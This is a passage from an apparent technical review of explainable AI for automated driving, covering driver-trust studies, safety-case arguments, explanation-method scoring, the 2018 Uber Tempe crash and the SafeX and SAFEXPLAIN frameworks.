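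A common reply to Rudin is that readable parts do not add up to a readable system. Imagine a detector that reports a man walking behind a van in only every other image, because his legs keep disappearing from view. A tracker passes an object on to the planner only after two reports in a row, so that the car does not brake for false detections. The planner brakes for every pedestrian the tracker passes on. All three rules are sensible and easy to read, but together they mean that the car never brakes for this man. A reviewer who checked them one at a time would probably approve them all. After a failure, an engineer could find the cause in the recorded reports within minutes, which she could not do with a single opaque network. But the team has to test the parts together to find it before anyone gets hurt.

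## Explaining the car's actions to drivers and passengers

A driver has a second or two to decide whether to step in and cannot look inside the network, whereas an engineer can spend days studying recordings to find out why a car failed to brake for a pedestrian. Researchers have tested whether short messages from the car, such as "pedestrian ahead", help people rely on it only as much as they should. Most of these experiments measure how people feel about the messages, and few measure whether the messages make anyone drive more safely.

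### Trust that matches the system

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behavior. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) follows *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) in defining trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. A driver who reads a text message because she expects the car to brake by itself is relying on emergency braking. Lee and See call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse when they reject what it can do. Kraus (2019) argues in *The More You Know* that drivers need trust calibrated to what the automation can do, because overtrust endangers people and distrust wastes the benefits.

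Drivers' reliance on a car depends on more than their trust in it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people also rely on systems to save time or effort. A driver who doubts her car may still let it drive while she answers a message in slow traffic, so researchers studying misuse have to observe what drivers do as well as ask them how they feel.

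Increasing a driver's trust in a car can make the car more dangerous. A supervising driver acts as a runtime monitor for the detector. If reassuring messages make her less attentive, and she catches 50% of the detector's misses instead of 90%, the driver and detector together fail five times as often, even though the detector has not changed.

A driver cannot learn the right level of trust from experience. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 100 and the car has to brake hard for a pedestrian once every 50,000 kilometres, she would have to drive five million kilometres, on average, to see one miss. Her trust also has to vary with conditions, because someone who learned to trust the system in daylight would trust it far too much on a dark road. The best argument for giving drivers explanations is that they need to be told how much to trust the system and when to trust it less.

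### What drivers and passengers can do with a message

SAE International, an engineering association, divides driving automation into six levels. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but drivers have to watch the road and step in when necessary. At Level 3, drivers may look away but must take over when the system alerts them to do so. At both levels, a useful message changes the driver's behavior within seconds.

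At Level 4, the car drives itself within its operational design domain and the people inside are passengers. An explanation may reassure them or help them decide whether to ride again, but they cannot use it to prevent a collision. Kim, Yeo and colleagues, in *What and When to Explain?*, describe the benefit to such passengers as a greater sense of control, which reduces anxiety. That feeling may be all an explanation can give a passenger, but it is dangerous for a supervising driver to feel in control without actually being in control.

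### What to say and when

When the car brakes for a pedestrian, a voice can announce what the car is doing ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both. A windscreen display can draw a box around the pedestrian to show what the system has detected, and a light can show the system's confidence level. Designers must also decide how much detail to give and whether to give it before or after the action.

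Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared messages about what the car was doing with messages about why. In a driving simulator, 64 students each drove 12 kilometres in a car that braked automatically for obstacles and jaywalkers, about a second after a voice alert. One group heard "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead", a third both messages, and the rest heard nothing. Those who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both, a large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only about the braking made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they took less care even with the steering.

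But the other five driving measures, including collisions, did not differ significantly. Based on the reported test statistic, the probability that chance alone would produce so strong a result is about 1.1%. The usual correction for testing six measures raises that to 6.5%, just above the customary limit of 5%.

Drivers rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable when they heard the reason for its actions. According to the paper, they felt worst when they heard both messages, but the printed scores show the opposite if higher means more positive, as the paper states. If the text is right, drivers felt worst with the combination that went with the safest driving, and a manufacturer that chose messages by customer satisfaction would reject it.

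Du and colleagues had 32 people ride in a simulated Level 4 car that explained its actions seven seconds beforehand, within a second afterwards, or not at all. On a further ride, the car asked for permission to act. Trust ratings were highest when the car explained its actions beforehand, and explaining them afterwards brought no measurable gain over giving no explanation. Neither anxiety nor mental workload differed significantly between the rides. However, some of the difference in trust may come from the events on each ride, which also differed. For example, the car announced a detour around heavy traffic in advance, but explained its reaction to an abruptly stopped truck only afterwards.

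*Why do I have to drive now?* describes a simulator experiment with 40 people, half of whom received an explanation after the car had prompted them to take over. Du and colleagues report that the explanations improved people's sense of understanding but did not significantly raise their trust. That is a poor result commercially but not necessarily for safety, since a driver who understands why the system handed over control may have good reason not to trust it more.

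The car cannot give seven seconds' notice in an emergency. At 50 km/h it covers 97 metres in that time, and the man behind the van appears only 25 metres ahead. The car cannot wait even one second for a voice alert before braking, so the driver hears the reason during or after the stop, and the explanation can mainly affect what she does next time.

A display of the car's uncertainty can alert the driver before anything goes wrong. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which showing this uncertainty at the edge of the driver's vision reduced workload and improved takeovers. For the pedestrian detector, though, such a display needs a better signal than the network's own confidence, which Yatbaz and colleagues found to be worse than guessing as a warning of missed road users.

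### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short videos of a simulated car that always drove correctly. Each person saw nine situations three times, with a different explanation each time. In one of them, the car slowed for a pedestrian. The correct message was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave a cyclist as the reason, and a third also announced that the car was merging right. These are the averages over all situations:

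| Rating | Correct message | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Confidence in the driving fell although the driving was identical. This reaction, which Kaufman and colleagues call surprising, is sensible if the message and the braking depend on the same perception system, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may also misjudge how the person will move. If separate software writes the message, the driving may be sound and the loss of confidence mistaken, but occupants cannot tell which design the car uses.

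The viewers could easily spot the errors because they were watching the road and had nothing else to do. Someone looking at a phone would miss most of them. Kaufman and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people without expertise tended to believe a system's explanations even when these were wrong.

Omeiza and colleagues tested whether vague explanations could keep a car's errors from making passengers feel less safe. They gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in virtual reality. On one ride, the car named objects precisely and got one of 22 explanations wrong, calling a car a van. On another, it got 12 of 24 wrong. On the remaining ride, the wording was too general to reveal any errors. For example, the car called a pedestrian a "road user" and a red light a "traffic sign". The car drove safely every time. Perceived safety averaged 4.93 out of 7 with one error,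 3.86 with 12 errors and 4.89 with vague wording. Anxiety averaged 2.79, 3.93 and 2.81 respectively. The paper's abstract states that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the difference of 0.04 points between the vague and one-error rides does not support that.

A manufacturer whose car often confuses pedestrians with cyclists could keep people calm by having the car call both "road users". This may do a passenger little harm as long as the car drives well, but a supervising driver would lose information that should make her watch the road more closely.

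### A stop for a shadow

Suppose the car is driving at 50 km/h in low sun. The detector misclassifies a tree's shadow on the road as a pedestrian, and the car brakes hard. The detector has not detected a man standing on the pavement nearby.

A faithful message identifies what triggered the braking. If a car mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and brakes, it can display "pedestrian ahead" and mark the spot on the windscreen. The driver looks there, sees only a shadow, and learns that the system may brake for shadows again on tree-lined roads. The needless stop is not evidence that the system misses real people, although she may take it that way. A more sensitive detector tends to brake for more shadows but miss fewer people.

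A merely plausible message only has to fit the scene. Suppose a separate language model looks at the camera image, notices the man on the pavement and produces the same words, "pedestrian ahead". The driver looks up, sees him and assumes the car was being careful, so an error has increased her trust. If he now steps into the road, she will expect the car to react to a man it never detected. Even a faithful message could mislead her in this way if it did not show which location it referred to.

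A driver who receives no message knows only that the car braked for no obvious reason. She may suspect a fault or wonder whether she overlooked something.

A rough calculation shows how far apart these conclusions are. Before the stop, suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is good, with one needless stop in 100, and a 20% chance that it is poor, with every second stop needless. Once she knows that this stop was needless, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a good system at

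0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 7%.

If the plausible message convinces her that the stop was justified, the probability rises to

0.8 × 0.99 / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 89%.

Without a message, it falls to 44% if she assumes she would miss the reason for one in ten justified stops. A plausible but unfaithful message is therefore worse than none, because it removes doubts she should have.

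### Whether explanations prevent misuse

Supporters of explanations argue that drivers who can see what the car has detected will notice when it is wrong. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He et al., 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. Each driver met six hazards, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked car, that the system neither reacted to nor warned about. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the system had detected, some saw its planned path as a green line, some saw both, and some saw neither. On these displays, a failure appeared as a missing box around the hazard, a green line running through it, or both.

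Compared with no display, the boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points on a scale that went up to 7. These ratings were 0.45 points lower with both the boxes and the planned path than with the boxes alone. Trust ratings, which averaged 46, were 15.5 points higher with the path than with no display, and 20.8 points higher with the path and boxes together, even though the system failed at every hazard in the test. The displays had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over in time, which they did in 186 of 218 cases.

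Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising drivers' awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. But the drivers rated their own awareness after each event, and someone who has just avoided a crash may well remember having been alert. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Drivers failed to take over in about 15% of cases. The team would have needed nearly 300 independent events per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of this rate, but they had about 55 per display, from 12 drivers.

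Another simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), links higher trust in automation to less attention to monitoring. If that holds on real roads, showing the planned path in a Level 2 car could do harm, because it raises trust but has not been proven to improve takeovers. The boxes seem better for a driver who has to supervise. Lower trust does not guarantee safety, though. At night, Wang's drivers trusted the system less and still took over successfully less often. Wang's discussion section describes their awareness as higher at night, but the results show it was lower.

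Messages can also distract people, as in-car voice systems measurably did in studies cited in *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026). In the paper's own experiment, 41 people sat in the passenger seat of a driverless car in virtual reality. One version of the car's voice commented on every event immediately. The other commented immediately only on an emergency vehicle, delayed two messages by 20 seconds and left out three. Participants rated the second version less interruptive (2.14 versus 3.71 on a seven-point scale) but also less useful (3.71 versus 4.51).

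Average trust was nearly the same, at 4.95 and 4.96, but people who already trusted automated cars tended to trust the quieter voice more, while sceptics tended to trust it less. The correlation between initial trust and the change in trust was 0.72. One of the omitted messages concerned a pedestrian crossing in full view, and leaving it out cut the usefulness rating from 4.71 to 2.39. A participant explained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event."

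The passengers' pupils also widened more during this event when the voice was silent. The passengers may have been watching more closely or feeling more uneasy, and pupil size cannot distinguish between the two. Small differences in the ratings also call for caution, because the interruption ratings for the emergency vehicle differed by 0.56 points even though both versions gave the same message at the same moment.

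A box on the windscreen could show a supervising driver the missing evidence without speech. She would have to be watching the road to see it, which she should be doing already.

### What simulators leave out

Nobody could get hurt in any of these experiments, and hazards appeared far more often than on real roads. At the rate assumed for the running example, a car would have to brake hard for a pedestrian in only about one in 4,200 drives of the length Koo used. Wang's drivers met six failures in one session and had practised responding to a failure beforehand. Someone who has driven for a year without a failure will probably be less ready, and a half-hour session cannot show whether a message would still help them.

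The participants were not typical drivers either. Koo's were students aged 18 to 27, and Hamid's passengers were between 19 and 30. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, criticise earlier research for relying on surveys and simulators and for including too many technology enthusiasts. They studied 144 people in automated vehicles in real traffic and inferred how they felt from their brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, video and voice. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* describes two experiments on public roads in which advance messages on a display eased anxiety and increased alertness and trust. Testing in real traffic makes these findings about feelings more credible, but they do not show whether explanations prevent collisions.

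That evidence would have to come from cars in ordinary use. A manufacturer could give randomly chosen cars different messages and compare how much their drivers watch the road and how soon they brake when the detector misses someone. The manufacturer needs recordings of those misses anyway to improve the detector.

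## Using explanations as evidence in a safety case

When a manufacturer applies for approval, its engineers may have test results, proofs, monitor statistics and hundreds of saliency maps for the same pedestrian detector. They have to turn this material into a safety case that an outsider can check. Test results belong in it because they show how often the detector fails. Researchers and assessors disagree about how much explanations can add.

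### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers start with a broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues started with the claim that the pedestrian-recognition component satisfies its safety requirements within the operational design domain. One branch of their argument covers the component's development and the other covers its deployment.

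One step of a safety case for the running example could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector fails in at most one encounter out of 200 |
| Evidence | A log of 600 staged encounters without a failure |
| Argument | A detector that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing |
| Supporting claim | The 600 encounters were independent and typical of those the car will meet |

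The supporting claim is the easiest to challenge. If 570 of the 600 pedestrians were on crosswalks, for example, an assessor could object that the detector may have learned to rely on the crosswalk. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and Wayve, uses a form of safety case that records such objections as "defeaters", which developers must either answer or openly accept as remaining risks.

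*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included people from the truck maker MAN and the assessment company TÜV SÜD, recommends separating risk arguments from confidence arguments. A risk argument covers whatever directly reduces the danger, such as the detector, the monitor and the brakes. A confidence argument gives reasons to believe the risk argument, such as evidence that the testers chose their encounters well.

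### Placing one saliency map

The manufacturer might submit a D-RISE saliency map of a woman on a crosswalk 25 metres ahead. The map highlights her legs and torso and leaves the crosswalk dark. The map belongs in the confidence argument because the car brakes the same way with or without it.

If the map is faithful, it supports the claim that hiding the woman in this image lowers the detector's score more than hiding the crosswalk does. It does not show that the detector would find her on a street without a crosswalk, since the detector may need evidence from both. The map also provides no failure rate, so it cannot support the claim that the detector fails in at most one in 200 encounters.

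To use the map against the crosswalk objection, the team needs several further pieces of evidence. They have to check that the map is faithful, edit the crosswalk out of the image and run the detector again, and repeat this on other images. Suppose the assessor picks 100 images at random and none of their maps shows reliance on a crosswalk. If the method reveals such reliance in a share *s* of the images where it exists, the 95% upper limit on the share of images with this flaw is about

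3/(*s* × 100).

With *s* = 80%, the limit is 3.75%. The team can estimate *s* only by testing the method on detectors with a planted flaw, and the limit still covers only how often the detector relies on crosswalks. To establish how often it misses someone, they have to stage 600 encounters away from crosswalks. If the detector misses no one in those encounters, the maps add little to the argument.

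A map that highlights the crosswalk would be more useful, because one such map is enough to raise the objection and show the team what to test. If they find the flaw this way and repair it, they can record that in the part of the safety case on the detector's development.

The team also needs a way to notice if the claim stops being true after release. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about industrial machinery, suggests an indicator that counts missed people in successive images. In their example, five misses in a row signal that the safety case may no longer hold. That threshold is too high for the running example, in which a fifth miss means hitting the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. The car also needs a second sensor, or someone to label the recordings later, to count the people it has missed.

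### Arguing that an explanation is good enough

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument that a component is sufficiently interpretable. Developers have to show that they chose a suitable method, that the right people get the explanation at the right time and place, and that those people can understand its format. The argument about the method includes a separate claim that the explanation is faithful. For the saliency map, the manufacturer would have to name the assessor as the audience and approval as the time, and provide the results of its faithfulness checks as evidence.

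They apply the pattern to a medical system from DeepMind with two neural networks. The first network turns an eye scan into a map of tissue types, and the second derives a diagnosis from that map. Doctors can follow this sequence because they work in much the same way, although neither network is interpretable. By contrast, the planner in KE:SAI's driving network can use information that is missing from the map engineers see. The medical system therefore offers a better basis for claiming that the readable map contributes to the result.

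Some claims about a pedestrian detector allow a much stricter argument. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, added a conservative processing step to compensate for imprecise boxes around pedestrians. They translated their argument for this step into statements that theorem-proving software could check, and found that the argument lacked some necessary claims.

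As a simplified example, suppose the added step enlarges every box by ten pixels on each side. If the original box is never wrong by more than ten pixels at any edge, the enlarged box contains the whole person. To prove this formally, the engineers would have to state the ten-pixel condition and the assumption that the detector drew a box at all. They would then know which claims to test. A saliency map doesn't give them a condition like this to use in a proof.

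A safety case can also cover explaining as one of the system's functions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) includes commenting on the driving situation and rejecting dangerous instructions among the functions of the driving model SimLingo. A plausible comment would satisfy the commenting function as worded, even if the comment had nothing to do with why the car acted. A manufacturer that wants to use the comments as evidence would need an additional claim that they are faithful.

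### Matching the explanation to the requirement

Priyadershi and colleagues judge explanation methods by the type of output they produce. They sort their 19 criteria into seven stages: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, runtime monitoring and incident investigation. They then score six classes of method, giving two points if the output can satisfy a criterion, one if it can do so partly and none if it cannot. These are the totals for all 19 criteria:

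| Method | Output | Satisfied | Partly | Failed | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Diagram of causes and effects, with effect sizes | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | Path from a cause to its effect | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A changed case with a different result | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Written chain of causation | Sentence with an action, its target and a reason | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
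| SHAP | Ranked list of features | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | Saliency map | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

To compare causal methods (the first two rows) with the others at a given stage, they calculate a gap:

Δ = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (2 × number of criteria).

On the four criteria for hazard identification, the structural causal model scores the maximum of eight points, and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scores three. The gap is (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%. Incident investigation and data management also meet this threshold, with gaps of 50% each. At the other four stages, a non-causal method does at least as well as the causal ones. Grad-CAM is admissible only for verification, which is where the manufacturer in the running example would probably use its saliency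 map.

The three verdicts stay the same if any single score is lowered by one step. But the team did the scoring itself, and outside raters have not yet repeated it. Five of the 11 criteria at the three decisive stages depend on the team's interpretation of the standards. The scoring also gives a causal diagram full marks for having arrows, even if every arrow is wrong.

### What the causal model missed

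Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six methods on a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. They distorted 1,996 recorded driving clips in seven ways at several strengths, which gave 79,840 cases including the originals. They then used the methods to find which distortions changed the car's planned path.

The structural causal model linked brightness, darkness and random image noise to changes in the path in all ten random splits of the data, but it never linked fog, motion blur, rain or a covered sensor to such changes. With a less strict statistical threshold, it also detected the effect of fog, but it missed the other three even at the most lenient setting. A plain comparison of the distorted clips with the originals showed that all seven distortions affected the path. The team attributes the remaining misses to smaller effects and to the way the statistical test handled the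 data. An engineer who relied on the causal diagram would have left rain off the list of hazards.

SHAP ranked the actual distortion among its top five features in 52.9% of the cases in which the path changed but the model's written reason did not. The model that SHAP was explaining accounted for only about 12% of the variation in path changes, which limited what SHAP could identify. In one case where the written reason stayed the same, a change in brightness moved the path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model identified a later symptom instead of the cause.

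The written reasons were a somewhat better warning than this case suggests. Among the quarter of distorted cases with the largest path changes, part of the reason changed in 48.4%, but the text gave no sign of trouble in the rest.

The team also tested whether a method could identify the distortion from its effects alone, as an investigator would have to do after a crash. It was right in 30.4% of cases, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common answer. Incident investigation is one of the stages where the scoring requires causal methods, but they do not yet work well enough to use there.

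### What counts as a cause

The scoring depends on the definition of "cause" used by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who distinguishes three levels of question. The lowest level is about association, such as how often the detector misses people who wear reflective strips. The next is about intervention, such as what would happen if someone put strips on a given group of people. The highest is about what would have happened in a particular past case if one thing had been different.

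The answers can differ sharply. Suppose the detector misses 11% of people at night and 1% by day, and strips make no difference. If 90% of people with strips are out at night, but only 10% of those without, the miss rates are

with strips: 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

without strips: 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%.

The reflective strips are associated with misses, but removing them would prevent none, because the cause is darkness. An engineer who spent her budget on pictures of reflective clothing would leave that cause unaddressed. This supports the decision to ask for more than an association. ISO/PAS 8800 also lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques, which makes the causal reading plausible, though the standard does not state Pearl's definition.

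However, engineers can apply Pearl's reading without fitting a causal diagram, by intervening directly: they change one thing in an image and run the network again. Priyadershi and colleagues did this when they distorted the clips, so their plain comparison with the originals measured the effect of an intervention, even though they call it correlational. That comparison detected all seven effects, while their causal model detected three. Engineers with access to the network will usually do better to run such experiments. A causal diagram is more useful for questions about the world outside the network, such as whether rain also changes how pedestrians behave, because engineers cannot change one thing at a time there.

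All four members of the team work for NVIDIA, which develops driving models and supplied both the clips and the model for the test. They disclose this and state that the scoring is independent of any NVIDIA product, but the company has an interest in which explanations assessors accept, and outside raters would be a better safeguard than disclosure. The results are not especially flattering to NVIDIA, since the written reasons that its Alpamayo models produce get only 15 of 38 points. These reasons tie with structural causal models for runtime monitoring and score best for model development, a stage with a single criterion.

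### What developers and assessors report

Brajovic and Huber describe veoPipe, a German project on bringing AI safety into automotive development, whose applications included pedestrian tracking on a test vehicle. The industry partners had already tried explanation methods as safety evidence and found them too unreliable for practical use. At best, the methods helped to find errors in a model, but they did not help to show that it was safe.

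Certification bodies interviewed for the project found it hard to set specific requirements because the field changes quickly. They suggested that companies could apply methods such as LIME or SHAP to show that they had recognised the problem. This is a poor standard of evidence because a company could meet it by producing an explanation that nobody had checked. Slack and colleagues also showed that developers can deliberately build a model for which both methods give misleading explanations.

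*AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, reports similar findings from 15 later interviews with experts in explanation and certification. The experts found explanation methods useful for discovering errors such as biases, and sometimes for communicating with other experts, but did not think the methods could show whether a model was safe to use. They lacked guidance on when to use which method and found it difficult or impossible to judge the quality of an explanation objectively. Some placed more hope in formal verification and in models that are transparent by design.

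*Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German white paper by Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues, also draws on expert interviews. It adds that a complete explanation of a model's general behaviour would be ideal for certification, but that experts consider it unrealistic. Explanations of individual decisions can reveal a bias but cannot guarantee that none remains. These reports share authors and mostly reflect German practice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. The interviews also record expert opinion and do not measure how well detectors perform with and without explanations.

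Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) accepts in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) that explanations help researchers and developers, but doubts that they can be used reliably in assessments. An assessor has more reason for caution than an engineer, because the manufacturer wants approval and may choose which explanations to submit.

O’Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, describes the work of exida, an independent company that assesses safety systems. Because several standard software checks do not directly apply to neural networks, exida recommends statistical methods that show which factors affect a model's performance. One of them predicts the failure rate in a new area from

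λ = Σ λ(*x*) *p*(*x*),

where λ(*x*) is the failure rate in context *x* and *p*(*x*) is how often that context occurs.

A saliency map could help engineers decide which contexts to include. Suppose a map suggests that the detector relies on crosswalks, and tests then show that it fails in 0.1% of encounters on crosswalks and 2% elsewhere. In a town where 90% of encounters happen on crosswalks, the overall rate is 0.29%, within the limit of 0.5%. In a town where only 60% do, it is 0.86%. The safety case would contain the two measured rates, which the engineers might not have separated without the map.

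O'Brien also notes that the industry has not yet agreed on how to show that a company has reduced AI risk to an acceptable level under ISO/PAS 8800. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under the standard, which covers the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese car maker Dongfeng. This fits Fresz and colleagues' expectation that certification will mainly examine how companies develop AI. Certifying management processes does not show that any particular detector is safe, whether or not the detector comes with explanations.

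Stan Zurkiewicz, chief executive of DEKRA, another testing company, has publicly called for explainable AI in vehicles. He told a summit in Paris that such AI can reach its potential only if people trust it throughout its life (DEKRA, 2025). That is a reason to want explanations, but it doesn't establish what an assessor should accept as evidence.

### Useful evidence or a distraction

One argument for including explanations in a safety case is that tests cover only the conditions someone thought of. Suppose a rare condition occurs in one encounter out of 1,000 and always makes the detector fail. Testers would need about 3,000 random encounters for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. If explanations suggest 20 possible conditions and the rare one is among them, the team can expose the failure by staging each condition ten times, which takes only 200 encounters.

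Critics can reply that the team may have spent 200 encounters and many hours on the wrong conditions, and that sensible-looking maps might make them less inclined to keep searching. An assessor may also give a vivid picture more weight than a table of miss rates. On this view, the manufacturer should put that effort into broader tests, better monitors and proofs instead.

The evidence favours using explanations to choose tests rather than to replace them. An assessor could give no credit for an explanation map on its own and ask for a record of every condition the explanations suggested testing, including those that proved wrong, with the test results. If none of 50 suggestions uncovered a real failure, the team has good reason to spend its time on something else.

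### A fatal crash in Tempe

Explanations may have a different role after a crash, when investigators already know that something failed. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

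The car's records showed that its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed its response by one second, because Uber had added a delay to avoid reacting to false alarms.

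With the delay and brakes of the running example, a car at that speed needs about 34 metres to stop, so it must react at least 1.7 seconds before impact. The software had detected the pedestrian more than three seconds before then. The records and Uber's knowledge of its own code were enough to explain why the car did not stop. The decisive errors were in rules that people had written, and investigators could find them without a saliency map. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking away from the road. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor.

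The records did not show why the classification kept changing. The bicycle she was pushing may have caused the changes, or the training data may have included too few people crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers could have removed the bicycle from the recorded sensor data and run the network again. If it had then classified her consistently as a pedestrian, they would have known to collect more examples of people pushing bicycles. But Uber could correct the tracking without knowing the cause, and it later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

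Priyadershi and colleagues propose that an explanation used in incident investigation should locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, establish whether the trigger was already known, and help to update the safety case. Investigators located the fault from the records. Engineers could separate cause from symptom by replaying the crash with the pedestrian's earlier positions kept and checking whether the car braked. The NTSB found that the software's design had not considered pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which settles whether the trigger was already known and identifies a hazard to add to the safety case. An explanation of the network would mainly have helped to separate cause from symptom, by showing whether the unstable classification had a cause that engineers could remove.

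Courts may also want to know how a model reached its decisions. Fresz and colleagues mention a case about the hotel-comparison site Trivago in which explanation methods helped clarify whether the company had misrepresented how its algorithm worked. A crash case would need an explanation of one specific decision, and the opposing side could ask whether another method would have given a different explanation.

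If a single network had turned Uber's sensor data directly into steering and braking, investigators would have had no series of classifications to read, and a written explanation of the car's action might not have described its cause. The manufacturer of such a car can store the raw sensor data and the exact version of the network so that investigators can replay a crash, changing one thing at a time.

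## Meeting both requirements in one design

SafeX and SAFEXPLAIN are two attempts to plan for both requirements together, rather than have one team add monitors and tests while another produces explanations. SafeX is a proposed framework. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, produced a development process, software and demonstrations.

### SafeX: a monitor that also answers questions

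Kuznietsov and colleagues propose SafeX at the end of their review of explanation methods for driving. Its central part is an explainable monitoring system that connects the driving software with the car's users. The system checks the output of each module (perception, planning and control), reports problems, and answers users' questions with information from the same modules.

The proposed design has two versions. In one, all three modules are opaque networks, and engineers add something readable to each. For perception, they add tools such as saliency maps and a random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote. The forest uses information about the surroundings to predict when perception is likely to be wrong. A concept bottleneck model checks the detector's output for pedestrians, and a decision tree checks the planner's decisions. In the other version, the modules themselves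 are readable. Perception uses a concept bottleneck, and the planner searches through named manoeuvres. Readable functions can also serve as a fallback when a monitor flags behaviour it cannot verify in an opaque network.

In the earlier example, a concept network scored the child half hidden by a parked car 0.9 for a head, 0.9 for an upright posture and 0.0 for legs. Suppose an opaque detector reports nobody, and the monitor's pedestrian check raises an alarm whenever the head and posture scores both exceed 0.7. The check would flag the child and the man in reflective strips, who scored 0.8 on both. It would also flag the round sign on a post, so the car should respond to an alarm by slowing down rather than braking hard.

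If the driver asks why the car slowed, the car can display "possible person, legs not visible". This message is faithful because the head and posture scores triggered the slowdown. But the message does not explain why the detector missed the child, which an engineer would still have to investigate.

SafeX is an untested concept, and there is little evidence for its two functions. None of the studies the review lists on auxiliary explanations, such as saliency maps, tested the explanations on users. For the monitoring, Kuznietsov and colleagues want several independent layers that check the opaque networks and each other, so that one layer can catch errors that another misses. This helps only if the layers fail at different times, which is less likely if they share a camera.

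Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues combine checking and explaining on a smaller scale in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*. Their framework, SafetyCage, flags individual outputs of a classifier as untrustworthy while it is in use, when the correct answer is unknown, and helps explain the errors. They note that most such monitors are themselves hard to interpret. An engineer who gets an alarm from an opaque monitor has to investigate the monitor as well as the classifier.

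### SAFEXPLAIN's development process

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated SAFEXPLAIN, a project with six partners and case studies on cars, trains and spacecraft. According to *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, a page in the EU's research database CORDIS, the project aimed to develop networks whose developers could explain why the networks satisfy functional safety requirements, and ways to explain whether a particular output can be trusted.

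Developers of safety-critical systems usually follow the V-model. On the left side of the V, they work down from safety goals to requirements and then to the design of the system, its software and its hardware. On the right side, they test each level against the one opposite. HiPEAC's *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems*, which announces a webinar by two of the project's researchers, describes AI development as directly conflicting with this process. For example, no programmer writes the pedestrian detector's behaviour at the bottom of the V, so a requirement to detect people wearing reflective strips has to become a requirement on the training images.

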